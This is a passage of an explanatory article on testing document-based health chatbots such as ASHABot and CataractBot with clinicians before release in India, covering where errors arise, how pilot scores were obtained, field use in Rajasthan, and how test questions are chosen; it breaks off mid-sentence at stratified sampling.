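# Testing a medical chatbot's knowledge base with clinicians before field release

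## How a document-based health chatbot works and what a clinician pilot is

A document-based health chatbot answers health questions using a collection of approved documents, such as treatment guidelines, training manuals for health workers and a hospital's instructions to its patients. These documents and any approved question-and-answer pairs make up its knowledge base. Hospitals, charities and technology companies build these chatbots for people who cannot easily reach a doctor, and in India several run on WhatsApp, which most users already have. The chatbots usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages in the knowledge base relevant to the question, and a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) then writes an answer from them.

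Before patients or health workers rely on such a chatbot, its makers commonly ask clinicians to read and score a sample of its answers. The makers then correct the documents or the software and repeat the exercise. The sample may hold a few dozen or a few hundred answers, while the chatbot may go on to give thousands that no clinician has read. The conclusions anyone can draw from good scores depend first on what can go wrong between a question and its answer, and on how much of that a clinician can see.

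### One question, step by step

Suppose a community health worker in Rajasthan records a voice message in Hindi asking how much iron syrup to give. She is an ASHA (Accredited Social Health Activist), one of nearly a million volunteers who receive three to four weeks of initial training. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot for these workers. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier one for cataract patients at an eye hospital in Bangalore. Both chatbots handle a spoken question in much the same way.

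Speech recognition software turns the recording into text. Ramjee and colleagues report that the software used with ASHABot wrote *saas* (mother-in-law) for *saans* (breath), *bhajan* (devotional song) for *vajan* (weight), and "Anna" for Antara, an injectable contraceptive. Word error rate, the standard measure of such software, does not reflect how much an error like this matters. It is (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of words the software substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words in a correct transcript. A twenty-word question in which only the drug's name is wrong has an error rate of 5%, which would count as excellent.

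Quality also varies widely between products. Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, tested eight speech recognition systems on 162 recordings of real clinical interviews in Kannada, Hindi and Indian English. Some did well on Indian English but failed on vernacular speech or on speech that mixes languages, which is how many Indian patients talk. Doses are a particular worry because a recording doesn't show the medicine packet, so the name and quantity can't be checked against it. Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, which covers software that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes.

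The next step is translation, since many of these systems search and write in English. Translation errors are hard to spot because they often read fluently. ASHABot's translator rendered "ASHA" as "hope", the word's meaning in Hindi. Examples from outside health chatbots show how serious such errors can be. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a French version of a medical exam question in which a 14-year-old boy who has grown breasts becomes a female patient partway through, so a case of male breast growth reads as ordinary female development. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) gives a Hindi translation that asks for the "meaning" of some numbers instead of their mean, and a Tamil one that omits the question.

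Some chatbots check for emergencies before they search. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes one for pregnant women in India. Fixed rules first flag explicit danger signs such as heavy bleeding or a seizure. If no rule matches, the software compares the question with 22 stock descriptions of emergency symptoms and, if one is close enough, sends the user a message written by experts instead of a generated answer. The language model can also escalate while it writes an answer. In a test of 150 questions, these safeguards together caught 78 of the 90 that called for urgent care, a recall (share of true cases caught) of 86.7%. Of the 12 they missed, ten needed same-day care and two needed immediate care. A question about a dose can also involve an emergency, such as a possible poisoning if the ASHA adds that the child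 has already drunk half the bottle.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) describe the standard search method in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. Before anyone asks a question, developers split the documents into passages, and software converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. When a question comes in, the software converts it into a vector too. It then typically computes the cosine similarity between the question vector *q* and each passage vector *p*, (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|), which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. The software keeps the highest-scoring passages (three, in CataractBot's case).

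The search can return a passage that is close in meaning to the question but does not answer it. A passage on iron for pregnant women and one on iron for infants share most of their vocabulary, and the ASHA has not said whom the syrup is for, so the search may return the wrong one. The nurse-midwives who help to answer ASHABot's questions complained about dose questions that omitted whether the patient was the mother or the newborn. The search may also miss the right passage, or the knowledge base may not contain one. Jha and colleagues stress a subtler failure, in which the passage is on the right topic but lacks the decisive qualifier, such as the point at which the patient should go to a hospital.

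Kim and colleagues had medical experts judge the top 16 passages retrieved for each of 200 medical questions, and only 22% of the passages were relevant. But their system searched a huge public collection that included PubMed, Wikipedia and textbooks, and a small set of chosen handbooks should be easier to search. The maternal health chatbot is a closer comparison. On 100 artificial questions, each built to need several passages, its search placed at least one directly relevant passage in the top five for 74 questions and in the top ten for 88. The chatbot gives the language model seven passages, so for between 12 and 26 of those questions the model would have had no directly relevant passage to work from.

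The passage itself can be wrong or out of date. During staff testing of ASHABot, three inaccurate answers came from discrepancies, such as inconsistent doses, in government-approved documents.

The language model then writes the answer. It is instructed to use only the passages supplied, but does not always do so. In the evaluation by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o used 49% of the relevant passages retrieved and Llama 3.1 used 28%, and both also used irrelevant ones. Newer models have replaced these two and the percentages will have changed, but an answer may still contain a claim that no passage supports or leave out a qualifier that the passage contains.

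Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 health studies in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*. They insist on separating whether a source passage supports an answer from whether the answer is true. If a chatbot faithfully copies a dose from an outdated manual, the answer is supported but false. The model can also produce a correct dose from its training with no passage behind it, but then there is little reason to trust the next dose it gives. An answer that is both supported and true can still be unsafe if it omits a warning.

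Finally, software translates the answer back into Hindi and, for a voice question, reads it aloud. A number or a term can change at this stage as easily as when the question was translated from Hindi.

If the passages do not contain the answer, the chatbot should say "I don't know". Some systems also pass the question to a person, and ASHABot forwards it to several nurse-midwives. An "I don't know" can also result from an earlier error, as it did when "ASHA" became "hope" in one question. These errors can also reach the nurse-midwives. When the software wrote "BCC" for the tuberculosis vaccine BCG, a nurse-midwife assumed it was a vaccine she had never heard of and ignored the question. When "weight" became "devotional song", the error did less harm because the nurse-midwives also received the original recording and could hear what the ASHA had said.

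Small error rates add up along such a chain. If each of six steps were right 97% of the time, independently of the others, all six would be right for only 83% of questions. This estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because later steps sometimes correct earlier errors. When asked about a newborn's "slow mother-in-law", ASHABot replied that there might be a translation error and went on to discuss slow breathing. In the cataract study, Ramjee and colleagues found that the chatbot answered 45 of 65 badly formed questions appropriately. Such correction works best when the garbled text is absurd, but text in which one real drug name has replaced another looks normal.

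### What the final answer shows

A clinician who reads only the final answer, or only the answer and the question as the software recorded it, would have trouble catching several of these errors.

| Step | Error | Visible in the final answer? | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Misheard word | Rarely; the answer fits the misheard question | The recording |
| Translation into English | Changed term, number or patient | Rarely, for the same reason | The original-language text |
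| Emergency check | Emergency not recognised | Only beside a question that still contains the danger sign | The full question, read by a clinician |
| Knowledge base | Source wrong or outdated | Only to a reader who knows the correct fact | A current guideline |
| Search | Wrong passage found | When the answer strays off the subject; seldom when it gives the right drug for the wrong patient | The passages found |
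| Search | Passage missing | As "I don't know", or not at all if the model fills the gap | A search of the documents by hand |
| Writing | Claim not supported by the passage | If the claim is false and the reader knows it; the lack of support never shows | The passage beside the answer |
| Writing | Qualifier left out | Only to a reader who knows what should be there | The passage or a guideline |
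| Translation back | Changed term or number | In the Hindi text or audio, not in the English draft | A bilingual reader |

CataractBot used the arrangement in the last row. Its doctors worked only in English, while patients could receive answers in Hindi, Kannada, Tamil or Telugu.

Even if a clinician spots a wrong dose, they can't tell from the answer alone which step produced it. The team might then rewrite a sound document when the fault was in transcription, which would leave the error in place. Most published evaluations also don't give readers enough information to locate such faults. Of the 157 studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, 110 reported no separate assessment of the search, and 116 reported no check on whether the retrieved evidence supported the answer.

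### Pilot rounds, and what they are not

A pilot round is one cycle of putting test questions to the chatbot, having clinicians or other experts in the field review the answers, and correcting the problems they find. Before CataractBot went to patients, a doctor and a patient coordinator recorded 153 questions that patients and their companions had asked over a week. The two evaluated the chatbot's answers, and hospital staff improved the existing documents and added new ones. Ramjee and colleagues write that the team went through this process three times.

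Field release is when the intended users, rather than staff or testers, begin to rely on the chatbot. A clinician pilot comes before release, but the word "pilot" is used loosely in papers. Jha and colleagues use it for the small live deployment that followed their offline tests. Reviewers seldom have time to read everything, so much of their work is spot-checking, or reviewing a sample.

A serious error is an answer that could plausibly cause significant harm if someone followed it, and a missed emergency counts as one. Similarly, Jha and colleagues gave their experts a scale for rating the worst plausible harm if the user follows the answer as it stands. CataractBot once gave three people a hospital phone number with an extra digit, which a senior surgeon had approved for the knowledge base. The number was plainly wrong, but the error was probably only a nuisance. A tenfold error in a child's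 dose could be just as hard to spot on the screen and cause serious harm.

People easily mistake a clinician pilot for three other kinds of evidence. One is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that anyone can use to score and compare models. *HEALTH-PARIKSHA* (2024), for example, used real questions from cataract patients and judged models against answers that doctors had checked and edited. A benchmark score measures how well a model answers those questions, but it is little help in finding a wrong dose in one hospital's documents, which is the purpose of a pilot round.

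After release, CataractBot added expert approval of every live answer, so a clinician judges each answer that a patient receives. A pilot gives a different assurance because clinicians read only some of the answers, and evaluators must infer the quality of the rest from those.

A clinical trial measures whether people who had the chatbot received better care or came to less harm than those who did not. Even high scores from reviewers cannot show this. Evidence from live care is scarce. Of the 157 studies Zhao and colleagues reviewed, 140 tested systems only offline, and just two included a prospective clinical study, which follows a system in live or nearly live care.

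When reviewers approve 200 answers, their approval covers only those answers. Extending it to answers nobody has read means assuming that users will ask roughly what the testers asked, that the reviewers noticed the errors in the answers they read, that the sample was large enough to include rare serious errors, and that nobody has since changed the model or the documents. Any of these assumptions can be false even if every answer in the sample gets a perfect score.

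## One pilot from first documents to field release: ASHABot in Rajasthan

Khushi Baby, a non-profit in Rajasthan that builds digital tools for health workers, developed ASHABot with Microsoft Research, starting from the open-source software behind CataractBot. The team published figures for nearly every stage, from the first documents to three and a half months of use in villages. ASHAs know the chatbot as ASHA Saheli (*saheli* is Hindi for a female friend). The ASHAs' supervisors, nurse-midwives with 18 months of training, answer the questions the chatbot cannot.

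### Filling the gaps in the documents

The knowledge base began as the government's seven-part training module for ASHAs. Khushi Baby collected 197 questions that ASHAs often ask and tested the chatbot on each one. It could not answer 76 of them (39%), mainly because the module did not cover the subject. The team added documents on the missing subjects and went through the process twice. The collection later grew to around 40 documents from the Indian government, UNICEF and other health bodies, according to Microsoft's article *How ASHABot empowers rural India’s frontline health workers* (undated, probably 2025).

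This exercise was good at finding missing material, which shows up as "I don't know", but less suited to finding wrong material. Ramjee and colleagues do not report how accurate the chatbot was on the 121 questions it answered at the first attempt, or how many of the 76 gaps remained at the end.

### The staff pilot and its repairs

In a pilot from March to May 2024, staff from Khushi Baby and the research team played the users, 19 as ASHAs and 10 as nurse-midwives. Khushi Baby's field workers, who work directly with ASHAs and nurse-midwives, asked 374 questions and rated the replies for accuracy and completeness. They judged 273 answers accurate and complete, 17 accurate but incomplete, and 9 inaccurate. The other 75 replies, a fifth of the total, were "I don't know". Of the 299 substantive answers, 3% were inaccurate.

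Three of the nine inaccurate answers came from errors in the government documents, so no change to the search or the language model would have fixed them. The team added doctor-verified answers to the knowledge base and instructed the chatbot to prioritize recent updates. The old passages apparently stayed in the knowledge base, so the fix depends on the model following that instruction whenever the search returns both versions. Ramjee and colleagues don't explain what caused the other six errors.

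Most of the "I don't know" replies came instead from problems in translation and transcription. The software inherited from CataractBot searched with an English translation of each question, which turned "ASHA" into "hope". The team compared three inputs. The original Hindi produced 32 "I don't know" replies, the English translation produced 35, and both together produced 32. They chose to send both, which gave three more answers than English alone, but the comparison did not record whether the extra answers were right. Sending both also let the model detect when the two versions did not match.

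The team wrote a small dictionary to correct misheard words. It began with four pairs, one of which changed "Anna" back to Antara, the injectable contraceptive. A list like this can only correct errors that someone has already noticed. Ramjee and colleagues give another example in their conference slides, where the software transcribed a request about Antara as one about Antarctica. The second, more general fix was to show the ASHA the transcript whenever the chatbot answered a voice question with "I don't know", so that she could see what had gone wrong and ask again. She did not see the transcript when the chatbot mistranscribed her question but answered it anyway.

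Testers also found the chatbot's Hindi "too pure", meaning too formal. Khushi Baby rated 26 answers translated by Microsoft's Azure service and by GPT-4, on a scale from 1 (very easy to understand) to 5 (very hard). Azure averaged 1.92 and GPT-4 averaged 1.58, so the team switched to GPT-4. With 26 answers and ratings that varied by about a point, a difference of a third of a point could easily be due to chance. The test also didn't measure whether the translations were accurate.

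The paper gives no second count of the 374 answers after all these changes.

### The formal review

For a more rigorous check, the team drew 50 of the testers' questions at random. Doctors, nurse-midwives and community health officers (nursing graduates who supervise the nurse-midwives) each wrote reference answers without seeing the chatbot's. A language model with a written scoring guide then compared the chatbot's answers with each group's. It scored six things: accuracy, how much of the chatbot's answer appeared in the reference, how much of the reference appeared in the chatbot's answer, repetition, plain language and the order of the information.

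For accuracy, an answer got the lowest mark if the reference contradicted any of it and the top mark if the reference supported all of it. If the answer contained something the reference did not mention, the judge recorded "NA". Omissions did not count against accuracy. The team refined these instructions by comparing the judge's scores with those of the paper's first author, whose background, according to Microsoft, is in human-centred design. The worked examples in the guide come from cataract care.

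Two doctors also scored answers directly, from their own knowledge. One read 63 and the other 100.

The published accuracy scores are consistent with average marks on a scale from 1 to 3, expressed as a percentage of 3, so even an answer with the lowest mark counts as 33%. Ramjee and colleagues don't publish the individual marks, but a reader can work them out from the averages and standard deviations. The third and fifth columns below come from that calculation.

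| Who or what scored | Compared with | Answers with an accuracy mark | Published accuracy | Lowest marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated judge | Doctors' reference answers | 22 | 87.88% | 4 |
| Automated judge | Community health officers' reference answers | 21 | 93.65% | 2 |
| Automated judge | Nurse-midwives' reference answers | 17 | 96.08% | 1 |
| Doctor 1 | Own knowledge | 63 | 93.65% | 6 |
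| Doctor 2 | Own knowledge | 100 | 85.00% | 5, with 35 in the middle |

In all three automated comparisons, more than half of the answers seem to have received no accuracy mark. The 96% is based on about 17 answers and comes from the comparison with the least trained of the three groups. The score is probably high in part because a brief reference answer contains little for the chatbot to contradict. The doctors' references are a more demanding test, and the chatbot contradicted them in about 4 of the 22 answers that the judge could mark. Its completeness score against the doctors' references averaged almost exactly 2 out of 3, the mark for an answer that includes only some of what the doctor wrote.

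Doctor 2's 85% corresponds to 60 answers with full marks, 35 with the middle mark and 5 with the lowest, not to 85 correct answers out of 100. The paper does not define the middle mark for the doctors, so those 35 answers could range from slightly imprecise to misleading. Applying the same arithmetic to the completeness scores suggests that Doctor 1 found something missing in 20 of 63 answers and Doctor 2 in 16 of 100.

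The field workers had rated the answers more favorably. They marked 3% of substantive answers inaccurate, while Doctor 1 gave the lowest mark to nearly 10%. They called 17 of 290 accurate answers (about 6%) incomplete, compared with 32% and 16% for the doctors. The samples and instructions may have differed, which limits the comparison. Still, the difference is what one would expect if doctors notice more problems.

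Field workers supplied most of the pilot's feedback. The paper mentions no clinical training for these workers, but they knew how ASHAs talk and what they ask, which doctors may not. Doctors verified corrections and approved additions to the knowledge base, wrote one of the three sets of reference answers, and scored a total of 163 answers. The language model made the comparisons with the reference answers. "Tested with clinicians" is a fair description of the whole process, but it doesn't mean that doctors reviewed the 374 pilot answers.

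Ramjee and colleagues write that they felt confident releasing the chatbot because its accuracy was 85% or higher in all cases. They mention no threshold set beforehand and do not report how harmful any of the wrong answers could have been. Khushi Baby and local government officials also approved the release. The conference slides list three of the accuracy figures under the heading of deployment safeguards, although a score obtained before release cannot stop a bad answer afterwards.

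### 107 days in Salumbar

Field release followed in May 2024 with twenty ASHAs and fifteen nurse-midwives in the Salumbar district of Rajasthan. A Khushi Baby field worker trained them in small groups for about 15 minutes. He warned the ASHAs that answers might occasionally be wrong, and asked them to report errors and consult their nurse-midwife when unsure. He kept in regular phone contact throughout, so participants had a good deal of encouragement to use the chatbot.

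Over 107 days the ASHAs sent 1,761 messages. One woman sent 555 of them, nearly a third, and two sent none. A few asked as many questions as they could because they thought someone was using the chatbot to assess them. The software classified 1,612 messages as clinical questions and 72 as small talk, and ignored the remaining 77 because of a bug.

Field workers had written the pilot's questions to test the chatbot. In the field, 1,040 of the 1,761 messages (59%) were taps on follow-up questions that the chatbot had suggested. These were probably easier to answer, because they had no spelling mistakes or misheard words and probably stayed close to the passages the chatbot had just used. They also led users beyond what they would have thought to ask, and one ASHA came across the term "toxoplasmosis" this way. A pilot that tests only the questions people come up with themselves would miss most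 of these messages, including any wrong answers that suggested questions tend to produce.

Of the 721 messages that ASHAs composed themselves, 470 (nearly two-thirds) were voice recordings and so depended on speech recognition, which had caused much of the trouble in the pilot. Background noise and regional dialects made the problem worse. Voice messages made up 27% of all messages but 38% of the questions that the chatbot passed on to nurse-midwives. This implies that it failed to answer roughly a fifth of voice questions, compared with about a seventh of the others. Some ASHAs saw errors in the transcripts and stopped using voice for anything critical. One preferred to ask her nurse-midwife which vaccine to give because she feared that a misunderstanding would lead her to give the wrong one.

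Overall, the chatbot replied "I don't know" to 264 clinical questions, or 16%, down from 20% in the pilot. The repairs may partly explain the drop, but the tapped questions may too.

Passing those 264 unanswered questions to nurse-midwives largely failed. The chatbot needed at least three relevant replies, without a tie on any conflicting point, to write a consensus answer. It sent 6,915 requests for help, of which nurse-midwives agreed to look at 1,491, and it produced 19 consensus answers. ASHAs heard nothing more from the chatbot about the other 93% of the questions. The 19 answers took an average of 59 hours, and by then the ASHAs had usually found an answer elsewhere.

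The nurse-midwives had no payment or other incentive to reply, which was one practical reason for not answering. Some also felt overwhelmed by the number of questions, and others did not want to leave a record of not knowing something. One declined to say how long a pregnant woman could safely walk, because the answer depends on whether the pregnancy is high-risk and she had no way to ask. In the pilot, ten staff testers had stood in for the nurse-midwives. They could confirm that the software forwarded questions and combined replies, but they couldn't show whether nurse-midwives with clinics to run would answer.

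The chatbot's "I don't know" was safe only if the ASHA had someone else to ask. One ASHA had accidentally given infants too much iron syrup, which is hard to measure when the child moves. She asked the chatbot what to do, but it could not answer, so she asked a community health officer, who told her that an extra drop or two would do no harm. Another ASHA asked the chatbot three times for a list of hospitals that offer free treatment under a government scheme. She never got one, so she sent people to the two hospitals she already knew.

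### Growing trust and less checking

At first the ASHAs tested the chatbot with questions whose answers they knew, and checked its other answers with nurse-midwives, doctors, handbooks or the internet. The answers held up, so they checked less often and began to rely on the chatbot directly. This was reasonable, and similar to the makers' own spot-checks before release. But each ASHA checked only a small sample, and she could judge answers herself only on topics she already knew, where she needed the chatbot least.

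The chatbot's welcome messages also strengthened trust by naming the state health ministry as a partner. One ASHA told the interviewers that whatever the government says is correct. The "I don't know" replies added to the trust because users took them as evidence that the chatbot answered only when it had the answer. ASHAs said they would lean towards the chatbot if its answer differed from their nurse-midwife's. They had some grounds for this, since nurse-midwives had given them wrong information before.

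ASHAs acted on the chatbot's answers. During a crowded session, one ASHA mixed up two babies born a month apart and gave each the other's vaccine. She asked the chatbot, which replied that she could give the missed vaccine the following month. "I was relaxed," she told the interviewers, and said that otherwise she would have gone back to the children's homes repeatedly to check on them. Ramjee and colleagues use this as an example of how ASHAs could ask the chatbot questions without being judged. The advice may well have been sound, but they don't report that a clinician checked it, and the home visits it replaced would also have been a safeguard.

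Microsoft's article includes a similar story about an ASHA named Mani Devi. A woman told her she had missed her period for two months but was not pregnant, and the chatbot's information gave Mani Devi the confidence to assure her that there was nothing to worry about. The article does not mention how anyone had ruled out pregnancy or another cause. It also describes ASHAs playing the chatbot's voice replies aloud, so patients can hear an answer word for word. In Salumbar, two women who had feared that Antara causes permanent infertility came for the injection the morning after their ASHA showed them the chatbot's reply.

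Ramjee and colleagues acknowledge over-reliance as a problem and write that some ASHAs overlooked the need to verify critical information even after the training. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which ASHAs often treated AI output as infallible, and in which health advice told as a story led them to rely on it uncritically in ambiguous cases.

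Users reported few problems with the chatbot's answers. Of the ASHAs interviewed, only the most active one mentioned answers that conflicted with what she believed, and she mentioned two. The chatbot recommended taking iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach, but she believed they should be taken at night after food, and her nurse-midwife agreed with her. She also thought that helping victims of violence was not part of her job. Ramjee and colleagues judge the chatbot right on both points. If it gave any wrong answers, the users did not report them.

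### Wrong answers in the field

The study did not systematically count wrong answers in the field. Staff and researchers monitored the conversations as they happened, but the paper doesn't report how many answers they checked or how many errors they found. A fifth of the chatbot's answers came with a poll asking whether the answer was helpful, and 95.7% of the replies were "yes", though the paper doesn't give the number of replies. The poll also doesn't measure whether answers were correct, because someone who doesn't know the right dose can find a wrong one just as helpful.

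If the chatbot had been wrong as often as in the pilot, 9 times in 299, about 41 of the 1,348 clinical questions it answered by itself would have received inaccurate answers. At Doctor 1's rate of 6 in 63, about 128 would have. Neither number is an estimate of what happened. The repairs should have lowered the rate, the voice questions may have raised it, the field workers may have missed errors, and a rate based on nine cases is uncertain by chance alone. The figures also don't show how many of the errors would have been serious. But a team that finds 3% of answers inaccurate in a pilot and then releases the chatbot should expect dozens of wrong answers within months. Nobody reported looking for them in a way that would produce a count.

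### Since the study

By the time of Microsoft's article, 869 ASHAs had joined and sent more than 24,000 messages, all in Udaipur, one of Rajasthan's 50 districts. That is about 28 messages each, compared with 88 in the field study, where a field worker encouraged people by phone. Some had used it only once or twice, while others sent up to 20 messages in a day. The article describes the nurses' combined answers as arriving within hours, which does not match the field study's 59-hour average unless the arrangement has since improved. It gives no accuracy figures. The team was exploring using more language models to check quality at a larger scale, and its long-term goal was to reach all of India's roughly one million ASHAs.

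The most recent evidence on use comes from Sehgal and colleagues, who include staff of both Khushi Baby and Microsoft Research. They interviewed 20 ASHAs from 12 villages in southern Rajasthan. Nineteen had heard of ASHA Saheli, but none had used it in the past month, and several seemed to confuse it with other digital tools. One said she had too much work, much of it digital reporting, and another said she could not afford the data for WhatsApp. Twenty women in one district are too few to show that use has collapsed, and the study was about how ASHAs counsel families, so it did not assess the chatbot's answers.

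ASHABot is not among the three AI projects featured on Khushi Baby's current homepage. The 85,000 health workers the page mentions use the organisation's wider data platform.

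## Choosing the questions that reviewers see

ASHABot's testers asked questions that field workers had written, but once the chatbot was in use in villages, most messages came from users tapping suggested follow-up questions. Reviewers can find errors only in answers to questions that somebody asked, so the choice of questions limits which errors they can find during a pilot.

| Source of questions | Over-represents | Tends to omit |
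|---|---|---|
| Staff or clinicians | Textbook topics, full histories, correct terms | Vague or misspelt messages, false assumptions, family and practical worries |
| Lists of frequently asked questions | Common topics in tidy wording | Rare problems, and the many ways of asking the same thing |
| Logs of real users | Heavy users, and whatever people asked an earlier service | People who never wrote in, and enough emergencies to judge |
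| A language model working from the documents | Full sentences, spread evenly over the documents | Anything the documents do not cover |
| Attempts to provoke failure | Rare and difficult cases | The ordinary questions that make up most traffic |

### Written, generated and logged questions

Clinicians know which situations are dangerous, and they can write a question about a seizure without waiting for a patient to have one. But they tend to include details that a patient would leave out. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined 60 clinician-written vignettes, or short case descriptions, from a test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health. The vignettes are in the first person, but they give exact symptom durations and, in half the cases, vital signs or laboratory values, so the clinicians had already picked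 out much of the information that mattered.

It is hard to rewrite such questions in a patient's voice without changing their meaning. When a language model rewrote the 60 vignettes, a physician found that eight versions had changed the urgency or the content. The team replaced those eight and tested six models. Accuracy was 81.8% on the original prompts, which required a choice of one of four letters, and 78.7% on the rewrites with free-text answers. It rose to 84.4% when the models had to answer the rewrites with a letter. Patient-style wording did not make the task consistently harder, and the answer format mattered at least as much as the wording.

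Sets written by staff are also usually small. In *Iterative Multidisciplinary Development and Evaluation of a Patient-Facing Social Determinants of Health Chatbot*, Maw and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that asks emergency department patients about housing, food and other social needs. A physician and a social worker wrote 27 scenarios, only four of them urgent, and a social worker played the patient once in each. Three raters, one of whom had helped write the scenarios, rated the chatbot's handling of safety in the four urgent scenarios as acceptable 42% of the time. This was partly because the chatbot was instructed to stop and alert staff in a crisis, while the raters expected it to ask more. Maw and colleagues state that the exercise does not establish safety under real conditions.

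People from the intended community can write questions that clinicians would not think of, though they need some help. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), coordinators had to steer writers away from textbook questions, such as one asking for two key practices that keep a mother healthy. The final questions often mixed medicine with family authority and traditional beliefs. Unsuitable questions can make a chatbot look worse than it is. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) describes a test in which Myna Bolo, an Indian reproductive health chatbot, was asked about official US guidelines on HIV prevention after a needlestick. The chatbot recommended a doctor's appointment, which earned no credit but was a reasonable reply from a chatbot built for the general public.

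A list of frequently asked questions takes little effort to compile, and it can cover many of the questions a chatbot receives because people often ask similar things. ASHABot's list exposed many gaps in its documents. But such a list usually has only one cleanly worded version of each question, and it is unlikely to include a problem that comes up once a year.

Language models can produce thousands of questions from the documents in an afternoon. For a chatbot at a Warsaw university, *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared 1,851 generated questions with 322 that 89 students said they had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' averaged 6.8. A typical student question was "Session end date?" The academic calendar was the right source for a quarter of the student questions that had a source, but the generated set had no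 calendar category.

The search put the right source in its top five for 82–90% of generated questions, depending on the set-up, but for only 53–55% of the students' questions. For 49% of the students' questions, no single fixed document held the answer, often because it depended on live or personal information. A model that writes questions from the documents will produce few like these, so its questions barely test the chatbot's "I don't know" response. The chatbot was not medical, and people may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot, so a medical chatbot will not show exactly the same gap. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) also found that systems did worse on human-written questions, but different search settings often ranked similarly on both kinds of question. Generated questions are therefore more useful for comparing versions of a chatbot than for estimating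 its error rate. Kucia and Gawlik advise collecting 50 to 100 real questions before launch, which most health projects could manage.

Logs of real users' questions are the best guide to wording and the mix of topics. A team without a live service can sometimes borrow logs, as Jha and colleagues did with 781 questions that pregnant women had sent to a platform that could not yet answer them. They caution that people may ask a working chatbot different questions. Endless Health and The Agency Fund are giving ten health organisations $20,000 each to build test sets, partly from their live services' data. Even a good log contains few emergencies. Only four of the 781 questions triggered the maternal health chatbot's emergency message.

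Some testers deliberately look for questions that a chatbot gets wrong. *CLINIC* (2025) includes instructions for altering medical questions by inserting a negation, swapping one term for another, misspelling a drug or mixing languages. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) used 16 versions of each vignette, including some in which family or friends played down the symptoms. It reported that the system underrated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that this figure comes from only four vignettes, two on asthma and two on diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). The system failed in 33 of the 64 responses to these vignettes, but on only one of the four in their plain versions. A test like this is a good way to discover that a chatbot can be led to underrate an emergency, but the 52% is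 a poor guide to how often that happens to users.

### How people actually write

Many Indian users type their own language in Roman letters. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects triage, the sorting of messages by urgency. They drew 3,153 messages in English, Nepali and five Indian languages from about 133,000 WhatsApp conversations at an Indian maternal health organisation. Of the 860 Hindi messages, 702 were romanised, as were 383 of the 523 Telugu messages. Most Kannada and Marathi messages were in native script.

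Human annotators, and then eight language models, labelled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to tell. The main score was weighted F1. For each label, F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision (the share of messages given that label that deserve it) and R is recall. The weighted version averages the three F1 scores in proportion to the number of messages with each label. Every model scored lower on romanised messages. The stronger models dropped by 1 to 8 points on average, and the largest drop for any one model and language was 24 points, in Nepali.

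That loss was much larger for routine messages than for emergencies. On average, the four best models labelled routine messages correctly 83.4% of the time in native script and 67.4% in Roman letters, while their emergency recall was 66.8% and 65.4%. They often labelled romanised messages too vague. One Hindi speaker asked "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", meaning what one should and should not do in the eighth month. GPT-4o labelled this too vague, although it handled a similar question in Marathi script correctly.

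People who write in different scripts may also ask about different things, so Khullar and colleagues compared the scripts using the same content. They had GPT-4o translate 453 prompts from HealthBench, a set of test conversations about health, into both scripts. The romanised versions still scored 5.4 points lower on average. GPT-4o probably spells romanised words more regularly than real users do, so the gap for real users may be larger.

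Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra triage errors among the 41 million people the organisation has reached. The estimate is in effect based on one message per person, and on their own figures most of the extra errors would be routine questions sorted wrongly. The models also missed about a third of emergencies in either script, which seems more worrying. Newer models may do better. But a pilot whose staff type every question in Devanagari, the standard Hindi script, would not test the form that most Hindi speakers in this sample used. It would also not test spoken questions, which many ASHAs preferred.

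Real messages also leave out facts that the answer depends on. A fever is an emergency in a newborn but usually not in an older child. If a pregnant woman says the baby is not moving much, the urgency depends on how far along she is. In the expert review of the maternal health chatbot, one of the two seriously incorrect answers reassured a woman by assuming a stage of pregnancy she had not stated.

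Users sometimes leave out an important fact and mention it later. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) analysed 11,000 English-language health conversations with general chatbots, and in 45% of them the user sent more than one message. In one, a person asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had said it was genetic. A test made of single questions can't show whether a chatbot asks for the missing fact or changes its advice after getting it. Testers could leave the patient's age or stage of pregnancy out of the first message and provide it only when the chatbot asks.

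Users also build assumptions into their questions. In the same data, about 23% of messages asking about treatment were leading questions, which ask whether a particular drug will work instead of what would work. Two clinicians read 75 of these, and both judged the suggested treatment inappropriate in 18. Clinicians writing test questions would have to deliberately include mistakes like these.

### Random and stratified samples

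Once a team has a large pool of questions, it has to decide which answers clinicians will read. In a simple random sample, every question has the same chance of selection, so the sample's error rate is a direct estimate of the pool's. However, the sample will include few rare cases. If emergencies are 2% of traffic, a random sample of 200 will contain about four, which is far too few to judge how the chatbot handles them, and roughly one such sample in 57 will contain none.

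A stratified sample divides the pool into groups, called strata, and draws a chosen number at random from each. The team could review 100 emergencies and 100 routine questions. It would learn much more about emergencies, but the sample would no longer resemble the traffic, so the overall error rate has to be weighted:

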